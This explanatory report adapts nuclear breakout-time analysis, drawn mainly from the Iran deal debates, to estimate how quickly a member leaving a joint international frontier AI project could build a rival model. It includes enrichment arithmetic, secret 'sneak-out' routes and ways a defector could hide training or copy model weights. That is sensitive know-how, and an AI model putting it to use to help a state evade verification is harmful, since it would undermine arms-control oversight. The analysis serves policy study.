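# Breakout time for a state that leaves a joint AI project

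## Joint AI projects and what a member could take with it

A joint AI project is a program in which several governments jointly fund and control the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date. Researchers have proposed several, some to stop countries from racing each other toward dangerous systems and some to give smaller economies a system of their own. A member that left would still have the data centers on its territory and the specialists it had sent to the project, and it could use both to build a rival system. The time it would need to do so is its breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce the material for a bomb.

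### What it takes to build a frontier model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program running on thousands of specialized chips adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and the whole process takes months. Anyone who has the weights can then run a copy of the model on a small fraction of the number of chips used to train it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Countries might want to share the cost of training because it is the same however many people use the model.

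Most of that cost is compute: the chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity they draw. By the count of Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, 10,000 times as many as its ancestor GPT-2. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, extended past cost trends forward:

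| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These numbers are rough and may be too low. The training figures leave out salaries, and according to the memo, the head of the AI company Anthropic had expected training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier must also pay for experiments and failed attempts, and then start on the next model.

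Reaching the frontier takes leading researchers as well as money and chips. Abecassis and colleagues point to Meta, which had plenty of money and chips but still seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, in part because it lacked a critical mass of these researchers. They know how to prepare the data, how to keep a training run of several months from going wrong, and which published ideas still work at full scale. Leading labs mostly keep this knowledge as trade secrets and patent little of it. This matters a lot for a project that might lose a member, because a patent holder can sue someone who copies the invention, but a trade secret lasts only as long as the people who know it keep quiet.

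Data is the remaining input. Most of the data used to train a frontier model is already public on the internet. The expensive part is material that experts write or label by hand, which companies usually keep private.

### The proposals

As of December 2026, no group of governments builds frontier AI together, so the details of a joint project have to come from proposals. The most useful one for thinking about exit is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. It calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought warns that the note is work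 in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, but the note includes a draft treaty in plain English, and most proposals on this scale lack such detail.

Nine countries would found the project. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought picks because the semiconductor industry depends on them. The industry also depends on Taiwan, which could join later but would not be a founder because leaving it out makes China more likely to join.

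Members would get votes according to their investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, roughly those that refrain from training frontier models on their own. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies would get no vote. Ordinary business would need a simple majority, so in practice the United States could decide it alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or how to enforce the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

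If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States has 52 of the 77 voting shares until outsiders buy their 23%. That is slightly more than two thirds, enough to carry a major decision alone. This condition appears in Forethought's summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty. The imbalance is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries can get most of the benefits of a joint project from real influence over a small number of decisions, and that the United States is more likely to accept a plan that lets it run the project day to day.

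The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the development, and it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought does not specify how the other founders would divide their half, but an equal split would give each about 6% of the total. The plan also includes kill switches for the data centers and splits the model weights into encrypted parts that the founders hold separately. Both are safeguards in case the United States seizes the data centers once AGI exists.

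Abecassis and colleagues instead propose a partnership that would leave out both leading powers. Its members would be what they call bridge powers, countries with real AI talent and infrastructure but too little of either to keep up alone. In late 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities individually. The partnership would have a few core research sites, fewer than it has members, so that enough good researchers work in the same building. It would buy most of its chips from American companies. It would begin behind the frontier, whereas Forethought's project would begin at the frontier.

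Belfield outlines an option between the two, a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that starts with a pilot and later absorbs the remaining frontier projects. Access to advanced chips would be a main reason to join.

### What governments did in late 2026

The closest governments have come to such a project is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research lab with public and private backers. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on December 2, 2026, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year from public computers. Telecompaper's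 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint lab for frontier models and gives the second quarter of 2027 as its expected opening date.

So governments have founded a joint lab, but it is hard to call it a joint frontier project. A hundred million chip-hours a year is about 11,400 chips running around the clock. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that each of the seven large data centers for which the EU is offering companies money should have at least 100,000 chips. The lab's stated aim is to go beyond large language models through research that pays off too slowly for venture capital, and it is committed to open science. If a lab publishes its findings, a departing member takes away very little that outsiders could not also have.

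Other agreements that autumn went less far. Canada said in October that it would join Europe's supercomputer program, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. On November 9, six governments and a group of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed in the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to cooperate more closely on compute, defense and AI security. Sharing computers and test methods could be a step toward building models together, though countries can share both for years without doing so.

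### Why it matters that a member can leave

The case for a project like Forethought's depends mostly on its having no rivals. Developers who fear losing to a rival have a reason to skimp on testing and to keep going when they would rather stop. A project without rivals could slow down at the dangerous moments, and Forethought highly values being able to stop, even if no single pause lasted longer than a few months. Such a project could also limit the most dangerous uses of AI, and it could guard the model weights more easily. To prevent rival projects, members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approves and can check that the model will not learn to automate AI research.

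Suppose one member could quit and match the project within three months, and the others want to pause the project for six. Both sides know that the member could leave and overtake the project during the pause, so the pause probably does not happen. The project is then racing against one of its own members, even though nobody has left. If the member would need five years to catch up, a six-month pause carries little risk that it will overtake the project.

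Being able to leave credibly also gives a member bargaining power. Forethought lists ways other democracies could press the United States to accept a joint project, and one is to threaten to build their own, an "Airbus for AGI" named after the European aircraft maker. A country could still make that threat after joining. A few years of membership would, if anything, make it more believable, because the country would by then have trained people and working data centers.

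A member's exit seems to matter most when the project has a wide lead, because a project with a strong outside competitor is already in a race. If China stays out and keeps pace, one more competitor makes the race worse, but the project has no monopoly to lose. The bridge powers' partnership would be chasing the frontier, so a departure would not restart a race, but it would take away money, chips and researchers that the other members had counted on.

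### What a leaver keeps and loses

| | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Project data centers on its own soil, if the other members cannot disable them | Project data centers everywhere else |
| Chips | Those already in place | The right to buy new frontier chips |
| People | Its own specialists, if they come home | Colleagues from other countries |
| Methods | Whatever its people had learned by the day of exit | Everything the project discovers later |
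| Weights | Any copy it holds or manages to steal | The project's later models |
| Standing | | Its vote, its share of profits and, if it trains a frontier model, trade in AI products |

The last row has two stages under Forethought's draft treaty, which has no article on withdrawal but sets out what members and non-members get. A country that left and trained no model above the threshold would lose its vote, its investor's share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips. It could still count as a non-member in good standing, with paid access to some of the project's models and a smaller share of the profits. If it then tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, it would lose those too, along with all AI-related trade. A defector, meaning a state that leaves to build frontier AI on its own, therefore has a reason to hide the training for as long as it can.

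Losing the chip supply would hurt a departing member because there are few other suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies in the world, while the goods under international nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But several of those chip companies are in the countries that would found the project. If the Netherlands left, it would lose access to new AI chips, and the project might lose access to the Dutch lithography machines that chip factories need.

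How much a departing member keeps depends heavily on which country it is. With an equal split, New Zealand would leave with about 6% of the project's compute and any of its citizens who had worked there. The United States would keep half the compute. It would probably also keep the developers, since the contractors that Forethought suggests (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American or American-owned. A US departure would therefore be much like the US taking over the project and removing the other members.

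For any smaller member, the things in the middle column are worth most on the day it leaves. After that, its chips age, its methods fall behind the project's new ones, and a newer model overtakes the one it copied. The project no longer supplies replacements, so the member has to reach the frontier before what it took becomes outdated, or learn to produce all of these things at home.

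## How breakout time is calculated for nuclear weapons

Nuclear breakout time is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include building the bomb, which can take longer. Most of the public work on the calculation comes from the debate over Iran, whose 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers was meant to keep its breakout time at a year or more. The basic method is to divide the amount of enrichment a bomb requires by the amount the country's machines can do in a year.

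### Enrichment and the significant quantity

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and chemically almost identical. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3% and 5% for most power plants and to about 90% for weapons. Iran does this by turning uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spinning it in centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules toward the wall. A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many into a cascade, where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

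Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium and puts out P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of depleted waste, which engineers call tails. If f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, then two equations keep track of the material:

F = P + T

f·F = p·P + t·T

and a third gives the work:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

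The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope. According to the equations, making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3%, takes about 5,500 kg of feed and 4,800 SWU.

The 25 kg figure comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is about 27 kg of weapons-grade metal, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Some analysts use 25 kg in their calculations and others use 27 kg, so their estimates of the enrichment work needed range from about 4,800 to 5,400 SWU. The usual round figure is 5,000.

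### Dividing the work by the machines

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, did this calculation for Iran in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet written shortly before the 2015 deal. Iran then had about 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges, its first type, and each did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, they would together do 9,000 SWU a year, so the required 5,000 SWU would take 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

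Heinonen's estimate drops to three months if Iran starts with the 7.5 to 8 tons of 3.5% enriched uranium hexafluoride it already held, rather than with natural uranium.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is already done by the time it reaches 3.5%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 3.67%, the level the deal later allowed, a plant has to remove about 810 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in roughly 190. Reaching 20% requires removing about 155 more, and going from 20% to 90% requires removing only another 27.

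Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 blog post, shows the same pattern in SWU using a deliberately crude model of an Iranian breakout. Each kilogram at 3.67% takes about 4.7 SWU to make. Making one kilogram at 90% takes about 40 of those kilograms and another 40 SWU. So 188 of the 228 SWU, or 82%, come before the uranium reaches 4%. Less than 2% of the work remains once it reaches 60%. A 25 kg bomb takes 4,700 SWU to make 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium and another 1,000 SWU to finish. The total is above 5,000 SWU because, in the model, tails are discarded at 1.5%, when they are still twice as rich as natural uranium.

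Nine thousand centrifuges would take about six weeks to supply the last 1,000 SWU, half of Heinonen's estimate of three months. Heinonen does not show the calculation behind this estimate, but the extra time is presumably for rearranging cascades that Iran had built to stop at low enrichment.

The 2015 deal limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years and to keeping 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas for fifteen, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations. Starting from natural uranium, the breakout time is 5,000 divided by 5,060, or almost exactly a year. The permitted stock shortens this only slightly. Uranium hexafluoride is about two thirds uranium by weight, so 300 kg of gas holds about 200 kg of uranium, a fifth of what a bomb requires. Subtracting the enrichment work already done on that stock leaves about 4,750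 of the 5,700 SWU, which would take a little over eleven months.

| Centrifuges running | From natural uranium | With a low-enriched stock |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 IR-1s (early 2015) | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
| 18,000 IR-1s (all that Iran had installed) | 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 6,500 IR-1s (reported draft terms) | 9 months | 7 to 8 months, with 500 kg |
| 5,060 IR-1s (final deal) | 12 months | about 11 months, with 300 kg |

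The first three rows are Heinonen's estimates, and the last follows from the division above. Strategic Simplicity reaches a similar result with different assumptions. It counts all 300 kg as uranium and assumes Iran adds two cascades a month once the breakout begins. Under these assumptions, Iran has its 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium by the end of the seventh month and weapons-grade material about two months later. Rearranging the cascades brings the total closer to a year.

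### Why negotiators wanted a year

Before an interim agreement in 2013, estimates of Iran's breakout time were around two to three months. Heinonen argues that a deal should guarantee enough time to detect a violation and then make Iran reverse it. If Iran cheated openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks. If it tried to hide the violation, they would depend on samples from the sites, which would take three months or more to analyze and confirm. With a breakout time of two to three months, Iran could have broken out before the results were confirmed. A breakout time of one year would leave other governments perhaps nine months to respond, though critics questioned whether that was enough.

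This reasoning gives no grounds for choosing twelve months over ten or fifteen, and domestic politics seems to have helped settle the number. Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in the White House during President Obama's first term, said the administration needed a one-year breakout time to sell the deal to Congress and American allies. In a critique published before the deal, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) quoted Samore and argued that the one-year figure meant very little in practice.

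### The dispute over stored centrifuges

The deal did not require Iran to destroy the centrifuges it stopped using. About 14,000 would go into storage, and the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in the New York Times that Iran could bring them back during a breakout. The Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* is Kuperman's reply to two critics of that article, Samore and Graham Allison. In it Kuperman accepts that the official assumptions do give about a year, then changes them one at a time:

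- A bomb needs 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27 kg, which halves the time to six months.
- Iran converts a sixth of its 20% uranium from solid form back into gas and uses it as feed, which cuts six months to four.
- Iran reinstalls stored centrifuges, beginning with 1,000 of the more efficient IR-2 type in the first two months, which cuts four months to three.

The stored machines attracted most of the attention, but they account for only one of the nine months that Kuperman removes, partly because he counts them last, when little time is left to save. If he had applied only this change to the official twelve months, nearly doubling Iran's capacity after two months would have cut the breakout time to about seven months.

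Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, whose author had worked on the American fact sheet for the 2013 agreement, responded to the original article by citing how quickly Iran had installed centrifuges in the past. Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 the year after. Installing 14,000 in a few months would be far faster than anything it had done, and carelessly installed centrifuges tend to break. This is a good argument that Iran could not reinstall all 14,000 quickly, but a weaker one against Kuperman's actual figure of three months, which depends on installing 1,000 of the better machines in two months. At its earlier pace, Iran would have installed about 900 centrifuges in that time.

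The Brookings piece also notes that inspectors would spot the work almost at once. Detection matters for the response, but it does not slow an open breakout. Physical obstacles would slow it, so the American plan was to disconnect the spare machines and disable them in a way that took time to undo. FPRI doubted that this would hold Iran back for long. North Korea, the only country where anyone had tried it, reversed many of the steps faster than expected, and outside analysts could not find a method that would keep Iran's machines disabled for more than six months.

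Kuperman's critics had the better case on the uranium stock. The Brookings piece noted that the American fact sheet described a cut from 10,000 kg to 300 kg. Iran had never had 10,000 kg in gas form, so the limit had to cover solid forms too. The final deal did set the limit at the equivalent of 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67%, which removed much of the head start Kuperman had counted.

The amount of material needed for a bomb is harder to settle. Kuperman is right that the significant quantity is not a physical minimum, since experienced weapons states have made bombs with less. The counterargument is that a country risking war for its first bomb would want a design it could be sure of, and would also lose some metal in manufacturing. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about how cautious Iran would be, and the amount assumed changes the calculated breakout time by a factor of two.

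Destroying the spare centrifuges would have settled part of the argument. The Brookings piece opposed this because Iran would then have demanded factories to make replacements for worn-out ones, and a legal supply of new centrifuges would have made a secret supply harder to detect.

### What the number leaves out

A country that completes a breakout has enriched uranium gas in cylinders. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) lists the remaining steps as turning the gas into powder, making the metal core from the powder, assembling the core with the other components, and fitting the weapon to a missile. Former American officials thought these steps would take Iran about a year. According to leaks, Israel's defense minister received an estimate in June 2020 that Iran would need six months to produce the uranium and about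 two years to produce a bomb.

Analysts who agree on how quickly a state could make the uranium for a weapon can still differ widely on how soon it could have one. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American and Israeli estimates from before the June 2025 strikes on Iran. The Americans thought Iran needed one to two weeks to make the uranium and at least three months more to assemble a deliverable weapon. Israel's Mossad thought Iran could have a crude device in 15 days. The two governments shared intelligence, and much of the gap came from what each counted as a weapon.

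One bomb's worth of uranium may also be too low a threshold. A country with only one bomb would have to either use it up in a test or rely on an untested design that might fail. FPRI therefore distinguishes nominal breakout time, for one bomb's worth of uranium, from effective breakout time, for enough uranium to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon. Two bombs' worth would be enough only if the test worked, and North Korea's first two tests failed. A country that plans for several bombs takes longer to break out, which gives others more time to notice.

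Uncertainty about centrifuge output is another source of error. Iran's estimated breakout time in early 2015 was six to seven months, but it rises to nearly nine if each IR-1 produced only 0.75 SWU a year, the lower end of Heinonen's range. The IR-1 was the best understood of Iran's centrifuges, with years of IAEA reports on its output, and the United States reportedly had a set of them for its own tests. Estimates for the newer models were much less precise. One published estimate put the IR-8's output at seven to 16 times that of an IR-1.

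The calculation also doesn't estimate whether the country wants a bomb, so breakout time can fall a great deal without any sign that the country has decided to build one. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in May 2019. By June 2020, Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months to between three and six. But Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance and said it would return to the limits if the other parties met their obligations. That same month, the US State Department judged that Iran was not doing the main work needed to develop a weapon. The Arms Control Association concluded that Iran was pressing the other parties to ease sanctions.

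### Breaking out in secret

All of these estimates are for an open breakout, in which a country uses plants that inspectors already know about. Arms controllers call the secret version a sneak-out. *Appendix D* reports that American intelligence agencies thought Iran would more likely use secret facilities if it decided to build a bomb.

A country trying this could build an entire secret supply chain, starting at the uranium mine. Heinonen also describes a mixed route, in which the country makes low-enriched uranium legally at a declared plant and then moves it to a hidden one for further enrichment. The hidden plant can be very small because more than four fifths of the enrichment work is already done. Finishing one bomb's worth takes about 1,000 SWU. Iran's newer IR-6 centrifuges do perhaps 6 SWU a year each, so a single cascade of 170 could do this in a year.

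Analysts cannot calculate a breakout time for a plant they do not know about, because they cannot count its machines. Heinonen notes that the Soviet centrifuge program ran for years without outsiders detecting it, and that Syria's reactor and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant both came as surprises. Iran's underground plant at Fordow became public only in 2009.

Heinonen adds a slower method, the creep-out, in which a country stays in the agreement but gradually exceeds its limits. FPRI considered a cap on low-enriched uranium especially vulnerable to creep-out, since Iran had to keep shipping out or converting new material to stay under the cap. Iran could stop doing so and blame a transport delay or a fault at the conversion plant.

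### Where the metric stands in late 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), the attacks destroyed or disabled all of the almost 22,000 centrifuges installed there. The institute had published breakout estimates for more than 15 years, but it gave none this time because it would have had to guess how many centrifuges had survived elsewhere and how much enriched uranium Iran could still reach.

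Other estimates are ranges. CSIS estimated one to three months if Iran could reach its whole uranium stock and had thousands of hidden centrifuges, and at least six to twelve months if it had lost the uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies' estimate of the time to a finished bomb rose from three to six months before the June 2025 strikes to between nine months and a year afterwards. The estimate had not changed by May 2026, despite a new war that began on February 28, because American attacks in that war had mostly avoided nuclear targets.

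Both inputs to the calculation for Iran, its uranium stock and its centrifuge capacity, are now largely unknown. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the last estimate of the stock, for June 13, 2025: 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, 184.1 kg to up to 20%, and about 8,400 kg to lower levels. The agency has no information about where any of it is today, and has had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kg of the 60% uranium may be buried at Isfahan, in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranian workers can still reach it through a narrow opening.

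The IAEA's access to Iranian sites did not improve in autumn 2026. In a confidential report of November 13, the agency told its members that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant since the 2025 strikes. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Six days after the IAEA's report, the Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* described peace talks as deadlocked.

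The 60% stock creates another problem for the metric. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that uranium at 60% can be used directly in a bomb, and that 40 kg would be enough for an implosion design. If Iran can recover that much and is willing to use it without enriching it further, the remaining delay is the time needed to build the weapon.

American and Iranian negotiators have discussed a deal that would leave Iran with no enriched uranium and no enrichment for some years. Strategic Simplicity estimates that even if such a deal also removed every centrifuge, Iran's breakout time would be only six or seven months, compared with about a year under the 2015 limits. In 2025 Iran was installing about six cascades a month, compared with the two a month the model assumes for 2015, and each new centrifuge did about six times the work of an IR-1. The estimate assumes that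 Iran still has centrifuges to install or can make them at that rate, which may be wrong after two years of bombing. If it is roughly right, the skills Iran gained after 2018 have shortened its breakout time by about half a year, and even removing every centrifuge would not restore that time.

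## What breakout time means for a member that leaves an AI project

Breakout time has no settled start or end point for AI, whereas analysts of Iran mostly agree on which interval they are timing, even when they disagree about centrifuges and stockpiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term in two ways. In one passage, it means how long an actor would need to carry out certain prohibited activities, such as making AI chips or secretly building a data center. In another, it means the time needed to succeed "once efforts start in earnest". Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. Their paper lists open questions, including how long North Korea would need to make a chip like Nvidia's H100 and how long breakout time ought to be, but gives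 no estimates.

For a member of a joint AI project, breakout time is the time from its exit, or from the start of its secret effort, to a chosen endpoint. An estimate means little unless the analyst states which start and endpoint it uses.

### When the clock starts

Breakout time is easiest to measure from a member's formal notice of withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a notice period of four months. In its example, a country outside the agreement that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. The outsider would still need a data center. The fastest build so far took around four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. So a member that gave notice when the chips arrived could probably resume development before the outsider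 finished building. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 sampled international agreements.

That reasoning reflects the interests of the country that wants to leave. The remaining members of a joint project would want a longer notice period, because it would give them more time to react. A defector also has little reason to give notice if it can begin its breakout in secret.

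Breakout time could instead start when the member seizes the data centers on its soil. The other members would probably notice this at once, since their own work on those machines would stop. This starting point gives the shortest breakout time, because it leaves out everything the member did beforehand.

Breakout time is longest when counted from the first secret preparation, but outsiders may learn that date only years later, if at all. Much of the preparation would also look innocent. A member that sends more engineers to the project or asks for its own copy of the training code might be planning to leave, or might just be a keen participant.

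Nuclear inspectors have a workable answer to this problem. The IAEA has to decide how quickly it must notice missing uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes the country that took it already has every facility it needs to turn the material into bomb components, has tested the processes, perhaps on dummy parts, and has built and assembled everything in the bomb except the nuclear material. The clock therefore starts only after these preparations are complete. The same approach seems right for AI. An estimate can start at exit, which has a date, as long as it assumes that the member already has its code, data and staff in place.

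### Where the clock stops

There are at least four possible finishing lines:

- **The project's capability on the day of exit.** The other members know what this is, because they have the model.
- **The project's capability as it goes on advancing.** The defector has to draw level with a moving rival.
- **A fixed dangerous capability**, such as AI that can automate AI research. The project may already be past this point when the member leaves.
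- **A decisive lead**, meaning one large enough that the defector can use it before anyone else can respond.

Take a member that prepares in secret for eight months, gives four months' notice, and then leaves and takes over its hosted data centers. It has no copy of the project's weights, and its own best model is as good as the project's was six months earlier. From then on it progresses at half the project's pace. Suppose also that the dangerous capability is one the project would reach three months after the exit, and that a lead is decisive once it equals six months of the project's progress. The results, in months, are:

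| Finishing line | From first preparation | From notice | From seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's capability on the day of exit | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Fixed dangerous capability | 30 | 22 | 18 |
| Decisive lead, if the project pauses at the exit | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| Project's capability as it advances | never | never | never |
| Decisive lead, if the project keeps going | never | never | never |

The member needs two months to make one month's worth of the project's progress, so closing a six-month gap takes twelve months if the project stops. If the project continues, the gap widens, and a year after the exit the member is twelve months behind. Depending on how breakout time is defined, the same facts can therefore give a breakout time of one year, three years or forever.

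The project's choices matter as much as the member's. If the project pauses on the day of exit, its capability stays fixed, and "never" in the fourth row becomes twelve months from seizure. Being able to pause is one of the main reasons to have a joint project, so its members should plan around the time a departing member needs to reach the project's exit-day capability. A longer figure that assumes the project never slows down would do little to help them judge whether they can slow down safely.

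A defector can also overtake its rival's current capability and still lose the race to a later milestone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between two rival powers in which the weaker one cheats from the first day. The weaker power passes the stronger one's frozen capability after twelve months. But if the stronger power waits out the pause and then restarts, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. In that case, the cheating worked only if two years of being ahead were useful in themselves. They might be if, for example, the weaker power could use its lead to disable its rival's data centers, but the model leaves that open.

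### Lag, catch-up time and the response window

Comparisons between AI developers usually give a lag in months, which Gan defines as the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how long the leader would stay ahead if it stopped improving. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's methods, and that help fades as it catches up. If the follower instead has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it, the lag is still six months but catch-up takes only 4.4 months.

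These numbers illustrate the distinction but aren't measurements. Gan takes the six and twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and gets the 81% by fitting the model to them. Still, they show why a published lag is a poor guide to breakout time. A lag describes where two programs stand today, but not how fast the one behind could move if the other stopped.

Breakout time can also be longer than catch-up time, because catch-up time is measured for a follower whose program is already running. A departing member may first have to get a data center working without the company that operated it and replace foreign staff who went home. In the example above, catch-up takes twelve months, while breakout takes sixteen months from notice.

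The response window is the part of breakout time in which the other members can still respond effectively. Gan calculates it by subtracting the time a response takes from the catch-up time. If the members in the example need two months to restart a paused project, they have to decide within fourteen months of the notice. If the departing member gives no notice and the others find out only at the seizure, they have ten months to decide.

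Slow detection can use up all of the breakout time. The IAEA's guideline is that detection time should roughly match the time a country needs to convert nuclear material into bomb components. An inspector who only just met that target could report missing material as the country was finishing the components. A joint AI project would have the same problem if it set the interval between inspections equal to its breakout time.

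### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The basic nuclear calculation divides the work a bomb requires by the work the centrifuges can do in a year. The same calculation can be applied to AI, with chips in place of centrifuges and arithmetic operations in place of separative work. Barnett and Scher say chips are convenient to govern because frontier training needs many of them, large numbers are hard to hide, they are easy to count, and few companies can make them.

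Suppose a member keeps 100,000 chips, and each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. A training run of 10^27 operations, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about nine and a half months. The arithmetic is as simple as it is for Iran, but nobody knows whether 10^27 is the right numerator.

AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity that analysts use for uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, and therefore proposes conservative limits. Under Forethought's draft treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. The project could also change the 10^27 threshold as it learned more about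 what models can do and as training became more efficient. A member that crosses such a threshold has broken a rule, but its model may not be dangerous, and a member that stays below the threshold may still have a dangerous model.

The endpoint for nuclear breakout is also partly a convention, since uranium enriched to 60% can already fuel a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), even a simple gun-type design, the kind dropped on Hiroshima, might work with perhaps 120 kg of it. The disagreement about uranium is therefore between a few known designs, and analysts can work out a breakout time for each. For AI, they would also have to guess which designs to consider.

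The AI target also changes over time, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. The frontier advances, which makes it harder for a defector to catch up. But better methods reduce the compute needed to reach any given capability, so each year a defector with the same chips would need less time to reach a fixed dangerous capability. Forethought describes an extreme scenario in which training becomes 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that efficiency, the nine-and-a-half-month run above would take about four minutes. Even a threefold improvement would shorten it to a little over three months.

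The nuclear analogy is weakest when it comes to copying. Stealing enriched uranium takes it from its owner, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original, and can then make as many further copies as it likes. A defector that left with usable weights would immediately have the project's exit-day capability, regardless of what its own chips could have trained. Methods spread in the same way. If most of a follower's progress comes from the leader, as in Gan's scenario, a defector's breakout time depends partly on how well the project keeps its secrets after the exit.

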